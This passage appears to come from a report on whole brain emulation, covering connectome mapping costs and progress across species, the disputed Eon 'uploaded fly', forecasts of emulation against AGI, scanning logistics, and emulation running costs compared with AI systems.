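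The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. For rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Schons calculates that for a complete map to cost $1 billion, the price would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

Google Research's PATHFINDER, an AI tool released in 2025, cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, according to Schons. It learned what neurons look like from thousands of tracings that people had checked. When software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores how plausible the resulting shape is. If the 80-fold reduction held across a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's estimate for proofreading would fall to between $90 million and $260 million, about as much as the imaging.

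Expansion microscopy uses a light microscope instead of an electron microscope. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent in nappies, which swells and can stretch the tissue to 20 times its original width. A light microscope can't separate details closer together than about 200 nanometres, but after a 20-fold expansion that corresponds to 10 nanometres in the original brain. Unlike electron microscopes, which produce only grey images, light microscopes can also show coloured labels for particular proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one version, LICONN, that imaged a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need more than 300 years to image a mouse brain, so finishing in five years would take nearly 70 microscopes.

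E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, uses coloured labels to tell neurons apart. Viruses carry genes for 18 proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes its own combination of them, which serves as a barcode. There are about 262,000 possible combinations. Where a tracing breaks off, software can look for the same barcode on the far side of the gap. In a piece of mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. However, neurons have to make the proteins while alive, so a person scanned this way would first need the viruses delivered throughout their brain.

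The table shows how far mapping and recording have come. The figures are from Zanichelli and colleagues, except the higher zebrafish count, which is from Janelia, an American research campus.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map that shows synapses | Neurons recorded together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten animals | About 150 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Brain and nerve cord | Cells in the top third of the brain |
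| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 to 140,000 | Whole brain, with proofreading under way | 70,000, once a second |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | 1 million, twice a second |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | About 100 |

### Worms

The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, took 15 years. The team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't handle the task, so they traced the neurons by hand on printed photographs with coloured pens. The map they published in 1986 combined slices from five animals. Later maps showed that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

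Critics of brain emulation often point out that nobody has yet built a working emulation of a worm. Schons replies that worms are unusually hard to record. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that no tracking software can follow. This helps explain why recordings cover only about half of the neurons. With this reply, Schons also concedes that a map without good recordings wasn't enough to emulate even 300 neurons.

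BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, is the most complete attempt so far to simulate a worm. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real one does. When its builders removed the synapses, the worm struggled to move forward, so the connections between neurons contributed to its movement.

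The builders had direct electrical recordings for only five representative neurons, though. They set the synapses by searching for values that reproduced activity seen in living worms, and other values might have fitted equally well. The model has one behaviour, whereas real worms also learn, sleep and search for mates.

Other researchers have trained artificial neural networks to predict a worm's brain activity from its earlier activity, without modelling the underlying biology. With recordings from 284 worms, the predictions remained accurate for about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that extending them to roughly two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even then, the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

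### Fruit flies

In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading took 33 person-years, or about 19 minutes per neuron, compared with 11 hours per neuron for a team that traced a small sample in 2018.

The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model with about 127,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the sending neuron's predicted transmitter determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. The team had to fit only one value, the effect of a single synapse on the receiving neuron's voltage. They chose it so that a strong sugar signal would drive MN9, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, at about 80% of its maximum rate.

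They then activated and silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model's predictions were correct in 91% of 164 cases, which mostly involved feeding and antennal grooming. This is the best evidence so far that wiring alone can predict a good deal of what a brain does. But the test covered only a few simple circuits. Neurons in the model stay silent until something stimulates them, unlike many in a living fly, and the model doesn't include hunger, learning or a body.

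### Eon's fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a simulated body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), claimed that the uploaded fly had 91% "behavior accuracy". A video showed the fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described how the company had built the fly from published parts: Shiu's brain model, another group's model of the visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering.

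The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. It then reads the activity of a few output neurons, mostly descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. One sets the forward speed, two steer, and others start grooming or feeding. The body's movements then change what the fly senses in the next exchange.

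Separate controllers, which had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, move the legs rather than the brain model. In a living fly, the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, does this, but Eon left it out. Eon also used only a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons and chose by hand how strongly each would affect the body. The visual activity in the video had so little influence on behaviour that the company itself calls it somewhat "decorative".

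The 91% figure matches the score of Shiu's original model, which had no body. Eon's technical account gives no such score for the embodied fly.

Neuroscientists quickly objected to the word "uploaded". In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of Janelia says that any random network attached to the same body in this way might produce a walking fly. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington had been testing a similar idea, and got a fly's body to walk by connecting it to a simulated worm nervous system. They used trial and reward to train an artificial network that translated the worm's motor signals into leg movements.

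Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a simple script (groom if dusty, feed if touching sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Supporters of brain emulation were critical too. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains that a body with its own balance and gait can turn even noisy signals into steps. It calls for tests that compare a model's internal activity with that of a living fly. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an Eon adviser who had cautioned the company against claiming an upload without very good evidence. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly was not "a full blown copy" and that "embodied model" might be a better name.

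Brunton's experiment isn't an exact control for Eon's fly because, by Eon's account, the team set the link between brain and body by hand instead of training it. A more direct test, along the lines Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests, would replace the brain with a randomly wired one and keep everything else the same. The fly would probably no longer feed and groom at the right moments, since Shiu's model relies on particular pathways from the sugar neurons to MN9. That result would show that the wiring matters, which the 2024 experiments had already shown more rigorously, but it wouldn't show that anyone had copied a fly.

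A newer map, Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome*, covers the brain and nerve cord of a single male fly, about 166,000 neurons. It became available in 2025. In September 2026, *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, from Britain's public research funder UKRI, announced it as the first for any adult male animal, although researchers had mapped the male worm in 2019. Google's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* illustrates how researchers can now follow a signal from the sense organs through the brain to the motor neurons. A model built on this map might be able to drive the legs itself, without borrowed controllers.

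### Zebrafish

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so a microscope can record activity in most of the brain. According to *ZAPBench*, they are the only vertebrates in which this is possible at the level of single cells. The benchmark uses a recording of about two hours from one fish, whose head was held still in gel while it watched moving patterns and flashes of light.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the recording includes 70 to 80% of the brain's neurons, but they assume a total of about 100,000. If Janelia's count of 140,000 is right, the 70,000 recorded neurons are only half.

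Google Research (2025) and its partners at Harvard and Janelia have also been mapping the wiring of the recorded fish, which would give them data on both the structure and activity of one vertebrate brain. Janelia estimated that proofreading would take about 35 person-years and planned to release a fairly complete draft by the end of July. Some results are already out in *Recurrent networks across inter- and intra- regions*, a 2026 conference abstract from Harvard that describes a fish with synapse-level annotation across its entire nervous system and identifies circuits that loop back on themselves.

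Models of zebrafish still cover only single reflexes. One, simZFish, reproduces how a larva uses its eyes to hold its position in flowing water, and its builders got a robot to do the same. Another used the wiring of about 3,000 neurons from one fish to predict how neurons in 20 other fish respond to eye position. Its predictions matched the overall pattern, which suggests that some of what researchers learn from one animal's wiring applies to others.

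Predicting from activity alone has worked less well. A program trained on the fish's recordings predicted the next moment better than later ones, and extra training on two other fish didn't help. The wiring map should let modellers test whether adding structure improves the predictions. The Allen Institute in Seattle reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly in three to eight years.

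### Mice and humans

For mammals, researchers have only fragments. An American consortium called MICrONS recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex for close to 20 hours in total, then scanned a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. The scan contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected the tracings of just over 1,700 axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output.

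The next projects are about ten times larger. An American government programme, begun in 2023, funds work towards scanning 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. One team plans to use two 91-beam electron microscopes over five years. Scanning the whole brain in that time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. Funding changes in 2025 appear to have disrupted a Harvard-led project in the programme, though its technical work seems to have continued. Schons now thinks a whole mouse brain is possible in about five years for $100 million, but elsewhere in the same essay puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions.

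The Allen Institute's model of a column of mouse visual cortex has 230,000 neurons, about 52,000 of them modelled in detail. When it receives signals representing moving stripes, its neurons respond with firing rates and preferences for direction like those in living mice. Its connections are based on averages from many experiments rather than the wiring of any one mouse, and a patch of cortex produces no behaviour on its own for the model to reproduce.

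The largest map of human brain tissue, by Shapson-Coe and colleagues in 2024, covers about a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons removed while treating epilepsy. Imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Software identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, but reviewers needed more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron, and the first release included only 104 proofread cells. At that pace, proofreading a whole human brain would take 150 million working years. If proofreading were 80 times faster, it would still take nearly two million working years.

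Schons explains that the Fudan University researchers extrapolated all the wiring in their model of 86 billion neurons from an MRI scan of one of their own brains, rather than from a map of this kind. MRI can show the main routes between brain regions but not individual cells, so the team had to guess which neurons connect to which. They also left out most of the synapses so that the model would run. The model shows that a supercomputer can simulate 86 billion simple neurons, but it isn't a copy of the scanned researcher's brain.

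The Japanese model of the human cerebellum was also built from averages, namely cell densities and typical connection patterns. But it reproduced one reflex, in which the eyes follow a moving scene, and its cells fired at rates within the range measured in animals.

### Why a map doesn't reveal behaviour

An electron microscope shows where two neurons meet but reveals little about the molecules there. Modellers also need to know which transmitter the first neuron releases, what receptors the second one has and which ion channels make it fire. Two brains with identical wiring could behave differently if these molecules differed.

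Researchers are starting to add this information to their maps. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) describes Fish1, a separate zebrafish scan with 30 million synapses, in which coloured labels identify more than 40,000 neurons as excitatory or inhibitory. Harvard and Google, which released the scan, count 187,053 cell bodies in it, so more than three quarters have no label. The labels also don't show how strongly a neuron excites or inhibits others.

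Some signals between neurons don't travel through synapses. In worms, researchers used light to activate neurons one at a time while recording the others, and measured the effects between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the connectome predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapses with. Zanichelli and colleagues note that no worm model yet includes neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals.

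Recording a brain's activity helps but often isn't enough to model it, because different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties can produce the same activity. To tell these combinations apart, researchers have to disturb particular neurons and see what changes. A fly's brain has nearly 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to test. One proposal is to test only the roughly two million pairs (about 0.01%) that share a synapse. This assumes that neurons without a synapse between them barely affect each other directly. The worm results cast doubt on that assumption, but it may be safer in flies because worms rely unusually heavily on signals outside synapses.

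### Why nobody can record a whole mammalian brain

Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Electrodes reach deeper, but they damage the tissue they pass through, and each picks up only the neurons near it. In people, researchers depend on electrodes because the optical methods require genetically modified neurons. During brain surgery, a single probe has recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once, typically for 10 to 20 minutes.

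Current methods also can't record nearly enough data. Measuring every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second, fast enough to follow most spikes, would produce 14 billion measurements a second. The largest mouse experiment recorded a million neurons twice a second, which is 7,000 times fewer measurements. A human brain would require more than eight million times as many as that experiment produced. Scanning doesn't face the same limits because fixed tissue, unlike a living brain, can stay under a microscope for years.

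Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, then predicting the activity of larger brains from scans of dead tissue. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. Researchers could test it on small pieces of mammalian brain using datasets like MICrONS.

The predictions would have to be especially good to emulate a particular person. Recordings from other people could show how a type of neuron usually behaves, but the strengths of the particular person's synapses would have to come from the scan. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, combining data from many individuals.

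## When human emulation could arrive, and whether AI would come first

Published forecasts put the first human emulation between the late 2040s and the end of the century. Most AGI forecasts are earlier. These dates are all uncertain because they depend on guesses about how much biological detail an emulation needs and how fast scanning and neuroscience will advance.

### A forecast from 100,000 scenarios

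The best-known date for human emulation is 2064, from Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). Sandberg calculated it by generating 100,000 random scenarios and noting when emulation arrived in each. Later papers sometimes wrongly credit the date to the 2008 roadmap, which Sandberg co-wrote.

In each scenario, emulation arrives once three things are ready: an affordable computer that is powerful enough, a way to scan a whole brain, and the neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The model draws its inputs at random:

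- The level of detail centres on level 5 of the roadmap's scale, which covers voltages and ion channels, and typically varies by a level either way.
- The computing budget lies between $1 million and $1 billion, and a budget of $1 million to $10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
- Computing power per dollar follows an S-shaped curve fitted to past data, so its growth eventually levels off.
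- Serious work on whole-brain scanning starts within 30 years of 2014 and succeeds about ten years later, give or take ten.
- The neuroscience starts at the same time, but how long it takes is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Sandberg also ran the model with a second set of historical computer prices:

| | Main data | Alternative data |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival, if emulation ever arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
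| Middle half of arrivals | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Arrival before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Computers never become powerful enough | 20% | 51% |
| Hardware is ready last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning is ready last | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience is ready last | 35% | 51% |

The median hardly changes, but the share of failures more than doubles, and the most likely bottleneck shifts from hardware to neuroscience. Counting the failures, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 40% on the main data. Even this estimate assumes that brains are computable and that a scan can capture what matters, because Sandberg saw no way to put a probability on either assumption.

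The bottleneck affects how suddenly emulations would arrive and how much they would cost. If hardware is ready last, researchers would probably have emulated small animals by then, so people would have plenty of warning. $1 million would buy at most one human emulation. If neuroscience is ready last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after years of little visible progress. By then, computing might be so cheap that $1 million would pay for hundreds of emulations, or billions in extreme scenarios.

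Developments since 2014 have given the model mixed support. Supercomputers like El Capitan fall within Sandberg's budget and could, on paper, hold an event-driven emulation. But by the roadmap's estimate, level 5 needs about 5,700 times El Capitan's speed. Whether hardware is still the bottleneck therefore depends on how much detail an emulation needs.

Scanning has gone more slowly than the model assumed. If serious work began in 2023, with the American programme to scan part of a mouse brain, a typical scenario in the model has a whole human brain scanned by about 2033. According to Schons, the programme's goal for 2033 is to have the infrastructure for mapping a whole mouse brain. The model also leaves out the cost of scanning, which could run to billions of dollars. Sandberg warns that the results mostly combine his own guesses.

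### From small brains to human ones

Schons estimates when emulations could arrive, starting with small animals, from technology trends and conversations with dozens of experts. An accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could come in three to eight years and cost about $100 million. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

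Schons calls these figures optimistic. The mouse could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer. The human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

The human budget also depends on scanning getting much cheaper. Schons extrapolates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, more than the budget for the whole emulation. The late 2040s date is for a generic brain, so an emulation of a particular person would come later.

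The 2021 paper *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* extrapolates from past progress that recording every neuron in a living mouse brain is two decades to a century away. Emulating a mouse in the 2030s would therefore require inferring much of the brain's activity from scans of dead tissue. If that doesn't work, human emulation would probably be delayed too, since Zanichelli and colleagues expect a successful mouse emulation to trigger the massive investment that a human one needs.

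### Forecasts for AI

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts what kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience. The median probabilities were 50% for a machine-learning system, 15% for a brain simulation (a category that includes emulations of humans and animals) and 10% for something else, such as brain-like chips. The median probability that no such system would ever exist was 20%. Based on the average answers, if such a system does come to exist, the chance that the first will be a brain simulation is about 23%.

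The low figure for brain simulations seems to be about timing. The same experts rated brain simulations at 88% and machine-learning systems at 70% when asked what could have experiences in principle. One expert said past projects, such as part of Europe's Human Brain Project, had failed to meet their ambitious goals.

The question was about consciousness, so the answers are only indirect evidence about which technology will be able to do human work first. But 89% of the experts also thought it unlikely that a conscious computer system of any kind would arrive before AGI. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

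*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares AGI forecasts by method. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends both point to the 2030s. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 in the survey a year earlier. Outperforming people at every task is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI set.

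Emulation would come first only if AI progress matched the slowest of these forecasts and emulation met Schons's optimistic one. This is unlikely, partly because slow progress in AI would also leave brain researchers with less help from AI.

### Scanning one human brain

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. LICONN, a form of expansion microscopy, images about 1.3 cubic millimetres per microscope per year. At that rate, imaging a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. A newer design, ExA-SPIM, collects images 56 times as fast, but not sharply enough to trace neurons. The sceptical memo assumes that engineers can combine LICONN's sharpness with ExA-SPIM's speed, which would cut the work to 16,000 microscope-years. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, 16,000 microscopes would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion and finish in a year.

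The researcher davidad gave a much higher figure in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the written discussion of his plan for uploading people. Swelling a brain to 11 times its width would give it a volume of 1.9 cubic metres. At the imaging speed davidad assumed, scanning it in ten years would take 600,000 microscopes and cost $120 billion. The two estimates differ almost entirely because the memo's improved microscope scans more than 300 times as much brain per year as davidad's.

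Davidad also considered X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. About 300 X-ray stations at $10 million each could scan the swollen brain in ten years for $3 billion, if engineers first made the stations ten times faster.

| Method | Machine-years per human brain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Light-sheet microscopes, at davidad's speed | 6 million | Slow |
| LICONN at its present speed | 900,000 | Slow |
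| Electron microscopes with many beams | 190,000 | Images don't show which proteins are present |
| LICONN with faster optics | 16,000 | Nobody has combined the two |
| Synchrotron X-rays | 3,000 | Can label very few kinds of protein |

Labor and data storage would add to the cost of the microscopes. Technicians would cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks, each needing about an hour and a half of handling, or roughly a year of work for 1,000 people. The raw images would total about 10^21 bytes. Even compressed a hundredfold, they would cost $2.4 billion a year to keep in cloud storage, although the finished model would take up only a few petabytes.

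Two of the memo's details are wrong, but neither changes the total. The memo gives 6.5 hours as the time to image a block, but LICONN took that long to image a thousandth of one. With faster optics, a block would take about five days, and the total of 16,000 microscope-years is already based on that figure. The memo also says each millimetre block would swell to 16 centimetres across. The correct figure is 1.6 centimetres, so the gels would need only a thousandth of the planned laboratory space.

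A larger uncertainty is what the scan has to record. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). About 70% agreed that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in its wiring and the strengths of its synapses, but there was no consensus on which physical features matter. One round of staining shows four to six kinds of protein, so recording 20 kinds would take about four rounds. That would raise the work to 64,000 microscope-years and the cost of finishing in a year to between $11 billion and $16 billion. If the team later found it needed a different protein, it would have to start again with another brain.

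### What AI could speed up

Davidad ranks the steps by how soon AI could help with them. AI has been speeding up neuron tracing since about 2017. Building models of neural activity from wiring comes next, followed by smarter control of microscopes, and then the design of microscopes and sample-handling machines. The hardest step to automate is manufacturing the microscopes cheaply and keeping thousands of them working. Davidad thinks this would require AI that is nearly able to run a fleet of robots without human help.

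Sandberg, who took part in the same discussion, describes how AI could help when a model's activity doesn't match that of the tissue it came from. AI assistants could check the software, the scan and the original recording for faults all at once. If all three are sound, the model must be missing something about the brain. Working out what is missing takes a deep understanding of the field, and Sandberg expects that to remain difficult.

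Chemistry and biology limit the speed of other steps. The tissue takes days to set and swell in its gel, and cultured neurons need months to mature. A months-long trial comparing an emulated mouse with living ones can't be shortened by running the emulation faster, because the living mice can't be sped up.

The sceptical memo estimates how long all this would take if AGI arrived tomorrow and soon led to AI far better at research than people. Researchers would need to know at least some of the rules of learning before a mouse trial could be very informative, and they would need a successful mouse trial before risking a human brain. The memo's estimate for the whole sequence is around six months with about $10 billion of equipment and no failures, but it gives more than a year as the realistic figure. A cautious team might also test monkeys.

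Even a year seems too short for the project. Scanning a human brain in three months would take 64,000 microscopes, and the world currently makes a few hundred comparable ones a year. The project could build factories while its neurons matured, but they would have to increase production more than a hundredfold within months. A short mouse trial also couldn't show that an emulation would stay stable for a year.

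Schons doubts that AI will shorten the work so dramatically. AI may speed up some steps enormously, but there are dozens of interdependent steps, and many require handling tissue or using skills that take years to learn in a laboratory. Schons puts a human emulation about 22 years away. If half of that time is physical work, even perfect AI would leave 11 years. Finishing in one year would be possible only if physical work took up less than 5% of the time.

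The two views are closer than they seem. Some of those 22 years would be spent raising money, training people and doing one at a time the steps that a richer project could do in parallel. Only a few hundred researchers work on brain emulation today, while the memo assumes billions of dollars and very capable AI from the start.

AI's recent record fits Schons's picture of large gains in some steps and small ones in others. OpenAI's agents solved the fluid-flow problem in days, but a proof needs no tissue and a computer can check it. In brain research, AI has made proofreading far quicker, yet The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a new project to model the human brain in which researchers still plan to collect data over five years. Neither example tests whether AI can also plan and run huge numbers of laboratory experiments, which the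 memo's estimate depends on.

### The case for going faster

Davidad's plan to upload people before 2040, given unlimited funding, started from how quickly people react. Neurons must respond faster still, which leaves no time for chemicals to spread further than the tiny gap at a synapse. All other signalling must be electrical, and in brain tissue voltages exist only across cell membranes. An emulation could therefore ignore most of what is inside a cell, as long as the scan measured the membrane proteins that control how the cell responds. There are probably dozens of importantly different kinds, and davidad was about 70% confident that these proteins would be an obstacle.

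davidad proposed testing the approach on organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from human cells. Researchers can make them thin enough to record every neuron while the tissue is alive. They could then scan the same organoid and check whether a model built from the scan reproduces the recorded activity.

Sandberg was more worried about making this cycle of recording, scanning and modelling work. With so much data and so many adjustable values, a team might keep tuning a wrong model until it fitted, and never find out what was missing. Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, suggested that some important processes might involve the whole brain, so small samples would miss them. She also thought glia might matter.

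Readers objected that the argument covers only fast reactions. Much useful thinking takes minutes or longer, and people learn over hours and days through slower chemical changes. Davidad replied that uploads made by any process he knew of probably couldn't learn or form memories. He added that even uploads with these abilities wouldn't be enough to "save the world", which was partly why he was no longer pursuing the idea.

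How much extra funding would help depends on when AGI arrives. The sceptical memo estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would make emulation arrive only about nine days sooner after AGI, because better AI would redo most of the work. That estimate is a guess based on other guesses. If AGI is decades away, the same $100 million could pay for the small-animal emulation that all of Schons's later dates depend on.

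Hanson had a different reason for expecting emulation first: AI seemed to be advancing so slowly. For *The Age of Em*, he asked AI researchers how much of the way to human ability their own specialities had come in the previous 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10%. At a steady pace, the whole journey would take two to four centuries. Emulation needed only faster computers, better scanners and accurate models of brain cells, which Hanson thought could arrive within about a century. Engineers wouldn't have to understand how the brain thinks, just as a programmer can run old software on a new computer by imitating the old machine, without understanding how the software works.

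AI has since advanced far faster than those researchers' answers implied. Nobody has emulated the worm 40 years after its connectome was first mapped, which shows how hard it is to copy a brain without understanding it. Hanson may still be right that emulation is possible within a century, but his argument that it would come before human-level AI no longer holds up.

### Could brain research help AI first?

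*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that trying to emulate people would speed up AI long before it produced an emulation. Researchers would first build partial emulations, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. AI developers could copy whatever makes brains intelligent from this work into their own systems, without waiting for a complete emulation. The post concludes that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and that most projects would end up in that range.

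It also considers several ways around the problem. A secret project might keep partial results from AI companies, but it would have to do so for years while employing many specialists. Leaving out the rules of learning would avoid the most dangerous discoveries, but the resulting emulation would be about as useful as a language model. If researchers used machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge, the result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually become less human.

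At least one company, Flourish, wants to build AI from brain research. The post says the company has raised $500 million, and quotes one of its neuroscientists as wanting brain data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm".

The size of the effect is hard to judge. Even according to the post, few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. The sceptical memo uses guesses that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant research. Together these imply that the money would bring AI forward by 0.2% of a year, or about 18 hours. The memo's high estimate is four days. But these estimates treat emulation research as ordinary neuroscience, while the concern in the post is that it aims directly at the mechanisms behind intelligence. A single important discovery there could matter much more than the average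 suggests.

*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) makes an exception for mapping. Byrnes thinks the cortex and several other regions run general learning algorithms. A map of the cortex would mainly show what a brain has learned, much as a language model's weights do, and would show little about how it learned. Other parts, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contain hundreds of specialised circuits, including those behind hunger and social instincts. Researchers have studied few of these circuits closely, so mapping them could reveal a lot. Byrnes hopes this would help people design AI with humane motives while adding little to its abilities.

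Marblestone and Payne argue in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that large maps of mammalian cortex leave out the deep circuits involved in reward, self-control and social behaviour. They say that knowing how those circuits work could help developers decide what to reward an AI system for during training.

The exception covers only brain mapping. Byrnes expects that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate a person could also build brain-like AI, and that someone would do that first. If complete wiring maps of human brains existed by then, emulation might follow soon after, though it could still take years if, for instance, a scan had missed something important or a person's memories were hard to convert into a form that suits computer chips. In 2023 Byrnes thought it "not crazy" to hope for a complete wiring map of a primate brain in the 2020s and of a human brain in the 2030s.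 With three years of the decade left, nobody has mapped the wiring of even a whole mouse brain.

The danger that brain research speeds up AI is also smaller if AI can advance without that research. Today's language models draw little on neuroscience. If they lead to AGI within a few years, partial emulations will probably come too late to affect its timing much.

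## Whether emulations could match AI in cost and ability

At $2 per chip per hour, an emulation on 20,000 H100s costs $40,000 an hour to run. That machine can move synaptic data fast enough for at most one to three times human speed, so a realistic price for a subjective hour is $13,000 to $40,000. The sceptical memo that supplied the chip count allows for up to five times human speed, which would cut the price to $8,000. If engineers can't prune any synapses, the emulation needs 44,000 chips and costs $88,000 an hour to run.

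Buying the chips wouldn't change the price much. An H100 sold for $34,000 when it came out in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's hardware and abilities. At that price, 20,000 of them cost $680 million, or about $1 per chip per hour over four years of continuous use, not counting buildings, networking and power.

Electricity alone would be expensive. A modern AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a data centre's total draw at roughly twice that of its chips. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for 20,000 chips at full load would cost about $4,000 an hour.

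### Compared with a worker and with AI

The memo assumes a senior knowledge worker costs $200 an hour. At that rate, an hour of emulated thought costs about 65 to 200 times as much as an hour of the same person's time.

This comparison understates the cost of emulations because it leaves out the cost of making them. If scanning and modelling a person cost $10 billion, that would add $114,000 to the cost of each hour if one copy ran continuously for ten years, or $114 if a thousand copies did. An emulation also uses its chips while it sleeps, unless its owner keeps restarting it from a rested state.

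The comparison is unfair to emulations in another respect, because $200 is the price of someone an employer can hire. If only a few people in the world can do a job and all of them are busy, no wage will buy another thousand hours of their time this week.

The cost gap is far wider between emulations and AI. In the memo's example, an AI model writes a 2,000-word document, or about 3,000 tokens, for three to nine cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. An emulation that took four hours to write it would cost $160,000, roughly two to five million times as much.

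OpenAI's work on the fluid-flow problem is a better test than a short document, which is an easy case. It used 10,000 agents for at most 880,000 agent-hours, since not all of them worked throughout, and cost millions of dollars. If the total was $5 million, an agent-hour cost at least about $6 and a million tokens cost about $38. The same $5 million would run one emulation for 125 hours, or a little over five days. But nobody knows how many agent-hours equal an hour of a good mathematician's time. The figure also comes from a problem that AI solved, and the price per agent-hour is irrelevant for problems it can't solve.

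The memo assumes that a copy of a leading AI model takes 8 to 16 H100s, so the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead hold 1,250 to 2,500 copies. If future models need 100 chips each, the same chips could hold only 200 copies.

These counts understate what AI can do with the hardware, because each copy serves many conversations at once. With a smaller model, Llama 3 70B, 13 chips have room for about 21 very long conversations, so 20,000 chips could handle some 32,000. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, points out that an agent sends back much of the same text at every turn, so a system that reuses its stored results can serve many more agents. But the number of instances doesn't measure their ability, and one person who can do a task is more useful for it than 30,000 instances that can't.

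### How many emulations the world's chips could run

The memo's figures for the world's stock of AI chips come from a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Newer estimates are close to that. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's July figures, in which just over 60 giant data centres account for about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of deployed AI computing. That implies a world total of about 44 million.

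The total may be slightly high for July, since some of those data centres were still under construction, but sales figures suggest that it is about right for December. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the stock tripled in 2025, and cumulative sales reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, cumulative sales would reach about 53 million by the end of 2026. If installation takes three months, about 42 million of those would be running by then.

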